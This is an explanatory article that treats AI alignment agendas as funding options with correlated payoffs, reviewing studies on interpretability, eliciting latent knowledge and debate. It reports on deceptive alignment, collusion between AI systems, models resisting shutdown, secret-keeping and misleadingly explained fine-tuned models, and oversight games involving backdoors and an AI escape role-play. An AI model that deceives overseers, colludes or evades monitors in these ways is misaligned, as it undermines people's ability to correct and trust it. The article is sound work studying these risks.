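# Correlated payoffs and information spillovers between AI alignment research agendas

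## Background: research agendas as options with uncertain payoffs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including when the systems become too capable for those people to check every answer. Researchers disagree about which part of the problem is hardest and which methods could solve it, so the work has split into agendas, each a line of research with its own central problem and methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts one year of work into about 70 agendas, though the number depends partly on how the reviewers split and merged entries.

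A funder with a limited budget has to choose among these agendas without knowing what any of them is worth. One may greatly reduce the risk from AI and another may not reduce it at all, and it can take years to tell which is which. The funder can first pay for an exploratory project, a small piece of work on one agenda done mainly to learn how promising that agenda or another one is. For example, two researchers might spend three months finding out whether a technique that works on a toy model also works on a larger one. The funder then commits the main budget based on the result.

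### Arms, payoffs and beliefs

Statisticians and economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown payout rate, and must decide which to play next. The options are called arms, so for the funder each research agenda is an arm.

Here, a payoff is a rough score for how much putting the main budget into an agenda would reduce risk, with zero meaning no reduction. It combines whether a technique works, whether it works in time and whether AI developers adopt it. Any value is somebody's judgement rather than a measurement. The score is still useful because other people can dispute a funder's claim that one agenda deserves a 6 and another a 3.

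A funder who does not know an agenda's payoff can sensibly assign a probability to each possible value. This distribution is called the prior before a result comes in and the posterior afterwards. Its centre serves as the current estimate, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is. The width matters when the funder can learn more before investing. Suppose that one agenda certainly has a payoff of 4, while another has a payoff of either 1 or 7 with equal chance. A funder who cares about the average outcome and must invest today has no reason to prefer either. If there is time for an exploratory project, however, it should go to the uncertain agenda, because no result could change the estimate for the other.

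A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs both earns and learns with every pull, because each pull yields a payoff and some information about the machine. Trying a doubtful machine to learn about it means giving up a turn on the one that looks best. In research funding, earning and learning are more separate. A three-month pilot reduces very little risk by itself, and almost all its value lies in informing the larger decision that follows. If no possible result would change that decision, the pilot has no value as learning, however interesting its findings.

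### Three agendas

Interpretability is research on reading what a model computes from its internal states, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says it is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two common approaches. Researchers can reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into parts, then forming and testing a hypothesis about what each part does. Or they can start with a human concept, such as truth, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the internal states. Both approaches are hard. Single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once, and a small network that had learned modular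 addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) did it with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. If interpretability succeeds, researchers could use their knowledge of a model's mechanisms to predict its behaviour on untested inputs, or to catch dangerous reasoning while the model runs. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

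Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where its overseers cannot check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carrying out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the footage. The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

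People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, and two different reporters do equally well on those. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that produces the direct translator even in the worst case, and they test each proposal by trying to construct a situation in which it fails. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

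Experiments on ELK are usually more modest than this. Researchers train a model to hide or misstate something and then try to recover the truth. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts one case in which Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers often found the correct answer anyway. Probing is a white-box method, meaning it uses the model's internal states. A black-box method doesn't have access to these and might instead try to elicit a secret by writing the first words of the model's reply.

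Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings lose their value once the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In debate, the best-known method, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Researchers commonly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which human and machine judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) extends the comparison to training, where the judge's verdict becomes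 the reward. Ordinary debate is a black-box method, since the judge sees only the arguments. Scalable oversight would succeed if the judge's verdicts stayed reliable as the gap in ability widened.

### Results are noisy signs

The funder cannot observe the payoff *θ* of any of these agendas directly. An experiment yields only a result *y*, which equals *θ* plus an error *ε* that can be large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) pitted language models against one another in four games that stand in for oversight: a debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to hide and detect backdoors in computer code, and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. The paper rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. From the fitted ratings, it calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer,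 allowing for intermediate steps in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. The calculated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor contest and 9.4% for the escape game.

These percentages are estimates from a model fitted to games, which differ from real oversight. A funder who had supported only the debate study would think far better of scalable oversight than one who had supported only the escape game. Results also varied within debate, where judges improved with general ability on three sets of questions and stayed mostly flat on a fourth. A single exploratory project tests only one such set-up, so the funder should revise the estimate by less than the result alone would suggest.

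### Independent arms, and why they are implausible here

The simplest model of the funder's problem treats the arms as independent. Write *θ*<sub>I</sub>, *θ*<sub>E</sub> and *θ*<sub>S</sub> for the payoffs of interpretability, ELK and scalable oversight. Independence means that the joint prior is the product of three separate priors:

*p*(*θ*<sub>I</sub>, *θ*<sub>E</sub>, *θ*<sub>S</sub>) = *p*(*θ*<sub>I</sub>) × *p*(*θ*<sub>E</sub>) × *p*(*θ*<sub>S</sub>)

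If the errors in the results are independent too, a result *y*<sub>I</sub> from an interpretability project changes only the belief about *θ*<sub>I</sub>. For ELK, *p*(*θ*<sub>E</sub> | *y*<sub>I</sub>) = *p*(*θ*<sub>E</sub>). Slot machines plausibly work like this. The model is also easy to use, because it requires only one prior per agenda. Seventy agendas form 2,415 pairs, and a funder who drops independence has to specify how the agendas in each pair are related.

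The assumption is hard to believe even for the three agendas above. Interpretability and white-box ELK both need models to store what they know in a form that people can read. If models do not, it becomes harder both to read a model's reasoning and to read off whether the camera was tampered with. Poor results in one agenda therefore lower the expected payoff of the other.

The evidence on this point has been fairly good so far. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models represented the truth internally while their outputs were wrong or unreliable, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from similar work that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) showed eight models questions with several candidate answers and read from their internal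 states which answer each model recognised as correct. The method reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy with each class counted equally) of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance would give 0.25, and recognition stayed high when a model was hiding the answer. However, this is a single-author preprint, and identifying the right answer in a short list is much easier than explaining a plan that no human can follow. Sharkey and colleagues warn that models may rely on concepts people do not have, as they presumably must when predicting protein structures, which people cannot do unaided. The systems that worry alignment researchers most could therefore have unreadable representations even if those in today's models are readable.

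As a hypothetical example, suppose there is an even chance that representations will be readable in the systems that matter. If they are, spending the main budget on interpretability would have a payoff of 8, and spending it on white-box ELK would have a payoff of 7. If they are not, the payoffs would be 2 and 1. Debate does not read internal states, so assume scalable oversight has a payoff of 3.5 either way. The expected payoffs are then 5, 4 and 3.5, and a funder with no further evidence would choose interpretability.

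Suppose an exploratory interpretability project gives a discouraging result, and that such projects do so 80% of the time when representations are unreadable and 20% of the time when they are readable. Out of 100 such projects, 40 would give correct warnings and 10 would give false alarms, so the chance that representations are readable falls from 50% to 10 in 50, or 20%. The table compares a funder who gives each agenda a separate 50% chance with one who recognises that interpretability and white-box ELK depend on the same fact.

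| Agenda | Estimate before the result | After it, with independent arms | After it, with the shared fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| White-box ELK | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The funder who assumes independence now moves the whole budget into white-box ELK, which the same evidence has undermined. The other funder moves it into scalable oversight and does 1.3 points better on average.

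An encouraging result, which is equally likely, raises the chance of readable representations to 80% and the estimate for interpretability to 6.8, so both funders invest there. Averaged over the two results, the funder who accounts for the link can expect 5.15. The funder who assumes independence can expect only 4.5, which is less than the 5.0 expected without the project, so this mistake cancels the project's value.

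With other numbers the gap would shrink or vanish, and a 50% chance is probably too pessimistic for present models on simple questions. An ELK project that works entirely from a model's answers does not need readable internal states, so a failure to find them would be much weaker evidence against it.

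## What links the payoffs of two agendas

In the example above, the estimates for interpretability and white-box ELK fell together because both agendas depended on whether models store their knowledge in a form people can read. Such a fact is a shared unknown. Evidence about it changes the funder's estimates for both agendas without making either agenda better or worse.

People often confuse this link with two others. One is tool transfer, in which a method developed in one agenda raises the actual payoff of another. For example, a probe that detects lies would raise the payoff of debate if the judge could use it on the debaters. The other is joint use, in which a developer applies two techniques to the same system. Economists call the techniques complements if together they give more than the sum of what each would give alone, and substitutes if they give less.

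Suppose the funder already knew how an interpretability project would end. The funder would learn nothing from running it, so it would have no information spillover. But if debate needs the project's probe, somebody still has to build it, so the tool transfer would remain. Joint use matters later, when both techniques exist and a developer has to decide whether the second is worth adding.

### Shared unknowns

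Write *z* for the shared fact, such as whether representations are readable. The joint prior for interpretability and ELK is then

*p*(*θ*<sub>I</sub>, *θ*<sub>E</sub>) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*z*) × *p*(*θ*<sub>I</sub> | *z*) × *p*(*θ*<sub>E</sub> | *z*)

For any fixed *z*, the two payoffs are independent. They are linked only because the funder doesn't know *z*, and the link disappears once someone determines its value.

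Two agendas can share an unknown without having either of the other links. Suppose two companies each plan to train their next system with a safer but more expensive method, and the two methods have nothing technical in common. Neither method will reduce risk if companies refuse to pay the extra cost. If one company drops its plan because of the expense, the funder should expect less from the other method too. But no tool has passed between the methods, and their benefits add up because they would protect different systems.

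The effect can be stronger in one direction than in the other. In the earlier example, a discouraging interpretability result cut the chance of readable representations from 50% to 20%, and the estimate for white-box ELK from 4.0 to 2.2. Now suppose the funder runs an ELK project instead. Training a reporter can fail for many reasons unrelated to readability, so assume the project disappoints 90% of the time when representations are unreadable and 60% of the time when they are readable. A disappointment then lowers the chance of readable representations only to 40%, and the estimate for interpretability from 5.0 to 4.4. This drop is a third as large as the drop in the ELK estimate after the discouraging interpretability result. An ELK success is less likely than a disappointment, happening a quarter of the time, but it changes the estimates more. It raises the chance of readable representations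 to 80% and the estimate for interpretability to 6.8. All these numbers are illustrative.

### Seven techniques and seven failure conditions

A funder who wants to use shared unknowns needs to know which ones real techniques share. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made what they believe is the first dedicated attempt to find out. They had released a preprint with the same argument in October 2025. They define a failure condition as one under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They look for general conditions, which could defeat techniques that have little in common technically. They consider only techniques that build safety in through training or design, so they exclude monitoring and safety evaluations.

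Two of their seven techniques train a model on ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people give the ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI system that follows written principles. Three other techniques, including debate, belong to scalable oversight. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model directly, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, trains a new AI to reproduce the combined result, and repeats the process with the new AI.

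This section uses representation engineering as its example of interpretability research. The method finds directions in a model's internal states that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.

Among the failure conditions, deceptive alignment means a model pretends to share its developers' goals until they can no longer stop it. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly in many other domains. Dangerous generalisation means a model behaves well in training and badly in situations that training did not cover. In the table, ✗ marks a condition under which Dung and Mai think a technique may fail, ✓ marks one they think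 it withstands, and a question mark shows that they could not decide.

| Failure condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| Deceptive alignment early in training | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
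| Collusion between AI systems | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ? | ✓ |
| Emergent misalignment | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dangerous generalisation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

All five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten RLAIF. RLAIF has a sixth, because its feedback comes from an AI that might collude with the AI in training. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, dangerous generalisation. Debate assumes that a judge can check arguments more easily than the debaters can make them, and representation engineering does not. Representation engineering is applied after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that learned early to deceive might evade it.

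The pattern of shared conditions does not match the division into agendas. In the table, debate shares five conditions with weak-to-strong generalisation but only one with iterated amplification, although all three are forms of scalable oversight. A funder's estimate of how closely interpretability and scalable oversight are linked will therefore depend on which technique represents each.

The table is only a tentative guide for the funder, because Dung and Mai filled it in by argument rather than experiment and call their analysis highly exploratory. The table also differs from their text in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to either. If the text is right, iterated amplification shares three conditions with RLAIF instead of one. They also count extreme capability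 against Scientist AI in the text, where the table has a question mark, and their closing discussion leaves dangerous generalisation off the list for representation engineering.

Some of the individual judgements also look generous. Debate gets its tick for deceptive alignment because a successful debate would expose a deceptive model, and because honest strategies win in the cited formal results. But those results hold under idealised assumptions, and two deceptive debaters might collude, which the table lists as a way for debate to fail. Without that tick, debate and representation engineering would share two conditions, including deceptive alignment, the one that worries many alignment researchers most.

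A more serious gap for the three agendas in the earlier example is that the seven techniques don't include ELK and the seven conditions don't include readable representations. Dung and Mai do mention that representation engineering might fail if the behaviours that matter for safety have no stable internal representation. But they leave this condition out of the table, which lists the conditions they treat as general, even though it is the unknown that ties interpretability to white-box ELK.

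The number of conditions two techniques share does not measure the correlation between their payoffs. Two techniques that share one likely condition may be more closely correlated than two that share five unlikely ones. To calculate the correlation, a funder would need the probability of each condition and the chance that each technique fails when that condition holds. The study gives neither, so the funder would have to add their own estimates to the study's judgements.

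### Joint use and defence in depth

Dung and Mai care about shared failure conditions mainly because of defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that the failure of one does not cause a disaster. Engineers use it in nuclear power, where surveillance and emergency plans back up the plant's normal operation. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

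If disaster occurs only when every technique in use fails, a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten fail or none do, the risk is 10%, the same as with one of them alone.

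The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but not necessarily near the middle. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, and that they otherwise fail independently, with each one's overall chance of failure still 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, which is a hundred million times the figure under full independence and no better than the single technique that fails with probability 0.01. An eleventh technique would barely reduce this risk unless it worked under the shared condition.

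*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for layered techniques using the same multiplication and names independence as its weakest assumption, since a powerful misaligned AI might break every layer together. (The essay raises one minus the failure probability to the number of techniques, but it should raise the failure probability itself.) The essay replies that the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. That is a fair point about an AI that is trying to get past its defences, but it helps little when the defences fail without any such attempt. For example, a sudden jump in capability could exceed what both RLHF and debate can handle, whatever the AI knew about them.

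Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have nonetheless all published safety documents that mention their intention to use defence in depth, according to Foom, which interviewed Dung about the study. But Foom also reported that the conventional methods companies are known to use tend to fail in the same foreseeable situations. The table supports this in theory, since every condition that threatens RLHF also threatens RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation.

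Defence in depth is also a case of joint use. If either of two techniques is enough for safety, the chance that the pair works is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both work, so the pair can never be worth more than the sum of their separate values. If the techniques are independent and each works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time, so the second adds 9 percentage points to the first. They are strong substitutes even though they share no unknown and neither supplies the other with a tool. Positive correlation makes them stronger substitutes, and if they always failed together, the second would add nothing.

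A good result for one technique can make another less worth funding, even if it also makes the other look more likely to work. Suppose two independent techniques each have a 50% chance of working, and only one needs to work. Adding the second raises the chance of success by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. If a good result then raises the first technique's chance to 90%, the second is as likely to work as before but adds only 5 points. If the two also share an unknown, the same result would make the second look more likely to work, but there would be fewer cases where it is needed.

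Techniques are complements when one covers what the other lacks. In a 2020 piece on what other agendas need from interpretability, Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak point out that if an audit finds a finished model misaligned, it gives the developer no next step except to train another one and hope that it is aligned. They think this might suffice if misaligned models were rare and retraining quick, but they doubt it would be enough.

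Suppose a training method produces an aligned model 30% of the time and the developer, having no audit, deploys the first model it trains. The chance of a good outcome is 30%. Now suppose the developer has a perfect audit but a training method that never produces an aligned model. The developer will reject every model, and if a rival then deploys an unsafe system, the audit has achieved nothing. With both the audit and the better method, and time for three independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one aligned model is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%, which is more than the sum of the 30% and zero they achieve separately. If the same flaw appeared in every retrained model, the attempts would fail together and most of this gain would disappear.

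Some techniques may be impossible to combine in one system. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are largely compatible with the way developers train models today, in which a model acquires most of its abilities before it is aligned. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI calls for a new architecture. Two incompatible techniques are worth only as much as the better of the two. The weaker one can still be a useful fallback, for instance if models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down.

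Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of existing techniques, even over one that fails less often. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently, leaves a 2% chance. This advice treats agendas as insurance and does not consider what researchers can learn from correlated projects.

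They recommend much more work on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as an extra layer, because on paper dangerous generalisation is the only failure condition the two share. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, so they also want research on how models generalise from alignment training. They suggest publicly funded projects for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since competing companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance, and they consider Scientist AI the more tractable. They recommend these two as having the fewest failure conditions, but their table lists only two for representation engineering, the same number as for iterated amplification, and representation engineering costs little. They also call for political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety, and for more caution in deploying powerful systems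 if techniques turn out to fail together.

### Tool transfer

Research on one agenda can produce a tool that is useful to another, even if the two share no important unknown and no developer combines them. For example, an interpretability team might collect thousands of questions with verified answers to test its probes, and debate researchers might then use the same questions to score their judges. The questions would speed up debate research whether or not representations are readable. They would not be evidence that debate works, and a developer who adopts debate may never use a probe.

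Alignment researchers hope for larger transfers than this, mostly from interpretability. Kirk and colleagues divide what the other agendas need into research questions and tasks. A research question needs answering only once, so researchers can spend a lot of effort on it. A task, such as checking whether a given AI will let people switch it off, comes up repeatedly, so a tool for it has to be quick as well as reliable.

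They doubt that interpretability can settle whether debate rewards truth or just persuasiveness, a question they leave to game theory and social science. But it might help the judge within each debate, where a tool only has to explain one move at a time. Influence functions, an existing tool, estimate which training examples most affected a particular decision. If a debater's current argument traces back to a time it lied and won, the judge has a reason to be suspicious.

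For iterated amplification, a tool that compares two models would be enough, because the main danger is that a newly trained AI departs from its overseer's behaviour. People who trust the first system and can verify every change would have grounds to trust the last one, even if nobody could understand it in isolation. Recursive reward modelling, in which each AI helps people to judge the next, also needs comparisons, but there the helper AI could use the tool without any person seeing its output. Most other agendas need a view of the whole model's reasoning, which Kirk and colleagues expect to be harder to achieve but more useful. A breakthrough in explaining single decisions would therefore help debate a good deal but do very little for much of the field. Kirk and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose interpretability projects partly by which other agenda they think most likely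 to succeed. They also call for work on reinforcement learning agents, which reflects their view in 2020 of what advanced AI would look like.

More ambitious advances in interpretability would help several agendas at once. The most ambitious would be the ability to fully understand any neural network. Short of that, researchers might learn to identify a model's goal, detect its lies, or verify that it plans only for the short term and so has no reason to wait for a better chance to misbehave. They might find where a model represents what it has observed, and then search for beliefs that would make it misbehave instead of constructing every input that could. They might detect whether a model represents people at all, since one that doesn't would be less able to manipulate its raters. Or they might read a model's beliefs about how training differs from real use, and deploy it only where it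 couldn't tell the two apart. A deceptive model could still misbehave at random, on the chance that it was in real use.

Lie detection shows how such a transfer might work. In one example, two debaters, both under a perfect lie detector, argue over the first debater's goal. If they care only about winning the present debate, the first does best to answer truthfully, since the second cannot contradict it without being caught, and the judge learns the goal. If they have longer-term goals, both may decline to answer, in which case the judge learns that such goals exist but not what they are. The transfer is therefore incomplete for ELK, because a model that never lies can still withhold what it knows. The example also assumes a perfect detector, and Dingeto's test is far from perfect.

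Debate could also help interpretability. Two models might argue over whether a proposed explanation of a network is correct, with an interpretability researcher as the judge. But the researcher can also test the explanation directly by changing the relevant part of the network and checking whether the model behaves as predicted, whereas a debate judge often has only the arguments. So interpretability probably helps debate more than the reverse.

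A lie detector from interpretability research can raise debate's payoff, but it also makes the two agendas' payoffs more correlated. Ordinary debate does not depend on readable representations, but it starts to once the judge relies on the detector. If the detector then stops working on more capable models, debate gets worse along with interpretability.

A transfer can even lower the payoff of the agenda that receives it. Kirk and colleagues warn that punishing a debater whenever a tool detects deceit might produce more skilful deceit instead of honesty, and Dung and Mai share this worry about using representation engineering in training. Kirk and colleagues add that a filter that removes some models with bad goals could do net harm if the ones it missed were especially malicious. Only experiments can settle whether a given tool helps or harms.

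## What experiments show about spillovers from interpretability

If interpretability helps ELK, reading a model's internal states should help researchers find information that its answers don't reveal. Several groups have tested this since 2025. They plant a secret in a model, so that they know the right answer, and measure how often an auditor (a person or another model) uncovers it with and without an interpretability tool.

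The funder should treat any success with a white-box tool as evidence that models store what they know in readable form, which is the unknown that interpretability shares with white-box ELK. A success is evidence of tool transfer only if the tool beats the best black-box method, because a tool adds nothing if an auditor could find the same things by questioning the model cleverly.

### Models that keep secrets

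In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets. The Taboo models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The second family receives an ordinary question with a hidden instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like gibberish. These models obey the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but refuse to decode it. The third family answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. On tasks that required the secret, all three did far better than the original models did without it, and about as well as the original models did with the secret in their prompt.

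The auditor was always a smaller language model than the one under audit. It saw a single exchange, sometimes with the output of one technique, and then guessed the secret. There were two main white-box techniques. The logit lens converts the internal state at a middle layer into the words the model is most likely to predict at that point. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split an internal state into many features, few of them active at once, each intended to represent one concept. The most successful black-box technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue. A related technique has the model write the user's next message, since its secrecy training may apply only when it writes as the assistant.

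On ordinary questions, the logit lens and SAEs significantly raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readings from the original models, which had no secret to reveal, did not help, so the signal appears to come from the secret. The exception was the Base64 family, where the original model could already decode some of the text.

When the questions asked for the secret directly, prefilling and a related technique succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and on gender. In those two families, the white-box tools beat the plain baseline but not prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so there is often nothing to find in its internal state. No technique in the main comparison worked well on direct questions to the Taboo models.

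Prefilling's lead came partly from choosing the right opening words. The researchers tried ten openings per family on a separate set of prompts and kept the best. For gender, where guessing would succeed half the time, the ten openings succeeded between 44.6% and 88.0% of the time. An auditor who does not know the secret cannot select openings this way, and might not think of one that works over 90% of the time. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because the researchers tuned the white-box tools in a similar way. On the Taboo models, all ten openings failed. The researchers then noticed that a model would occasionally give the word in a foreign language. Asking for a translation while prefilling the reply worked very well, because training had suppressed only the English word.

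In an earlier draft, the Taboo and gender models were trained without any unrelated conversation, which biased their internal states towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good on Taboo. The final version mixes in ten unrelated samples for every one that carries the secret. A funder who acted on the draft would have paid for a transfer that was partly an artefact of the training data. Even the corrected models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that a secret that developed more naturally might be less concentrated and harder to read.

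This gives the funder good evidence on the shared unknown, showing that present models can hold readable knowledge that they refuse to state. It is much weaker evidence of tool transfer, because a method that took fewer resources usually did better. Outside auditors also generally got only black-box access to models before release, according to Cywiński and colleagues, so they could not use white-box tools.

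### When the model's own explanation is enough

The more skilfully someone questions a model, the less useful an interpretability tool may appear. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by controlling how much their models would reveal. They fine-tuned 720 small models based on Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts about a car, a film or a situation in which an AI might violate a policy, and the rule used between one and four of them. For example, a rule might be to say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

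A third of the models learned to give their true reasons. Another third learned to give false reasons, which cited only facts that the model's own decision rule ignored. The rest had no training in explanation. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 used this evidence to write a rule for predicting the model's decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 further cases. The table gives the percentage of those predictions that were correct.

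| What the auditor had | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten decisions and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions and an SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
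| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions and a vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the model's decision is to each fact in the input, and relevance patching is a more elaborate way of measuring the same thing. Both beat the ten decisions alone in all three columns, by 2.6 to 6.4 points. Asking the model for its reasons beat every tool when it explained itself honestly. When its explanations were missing or misleading, relevance patching beat asking by 3.3 and 5.6 points, respectively. The logit lens, the SAE and circuit tracing (which follows a computation from feature to feature) never improved on the ten decisions by more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes did worse than the decisions alone.

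The margins of error are about ±2 points at 90% confidence, but the comparisons between methods are probably more precise than that because every method was tested on the same models and decisions. The gain also depends on how much other evidence the auditor has. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading. When the rules used four facts, no method scored much above 60%, and an auditor could come close to that by always giving the more common answer.

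The decision-tree vote in the last row samples rules of the right form, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and takes the majority answer. It uses no language model and no access to the audited model's internal states. When the explanations were misleading, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much as that access, though real auditors would seldom know this.

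Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. For the models that decided on cars, they used each tool to score each fact. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the SAE methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. These tools picked up what the input was about, but the auditor needed to know which facts determined the decision.

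This helps reconcile the two studies. A secret word or the user's gender is a concept, so a tool that lists the concepts active in a model's internal state has a fair chance of finding it. A decision rule is a relation between concepts that all appear in the input anyway, so a list of active concepts reveals little about the rule. The original ELK problem, which asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, is closer to a secret word. Many questions about deception, such as whether a model behaves well only when it believes someone is watching, are closer to a decision rule. Success with secret words therefore gives limited reassurance about deception.

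Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits will be at least as hard as theirs, since tools that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to handle harder cases. That seems broadly right, but light fine-tuning of a small model may store a rule differently from long training of a large one, and the small model may not always be easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues also let Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the auditor. The agent ran 78 experiments and gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, without finding a new kind of signal.

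### A ceiling on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can contribute. Let *D* be the decisions that the auditor has seen, *V* the model's stated reasons, *W* the output of the tool, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's yes-or-no decision on it. Write *A* for the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach with the given information. Then

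0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the decisions, the reasons and the new case. Its unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides 0.693 nats.

To derive the bound, suppose the auditor thinks the model will say yes with probability *q* before seeing the tool's output and *p* afterwards. The best guess is the likelier answer, so the output can raise the chance of guessing right by at most the distance between *p* and *q*. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps this distance at the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The average of that divergence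 over all the tool's possible outputs is the mutual information. Since the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average, the average gain is at most the square root of half the mutual information.

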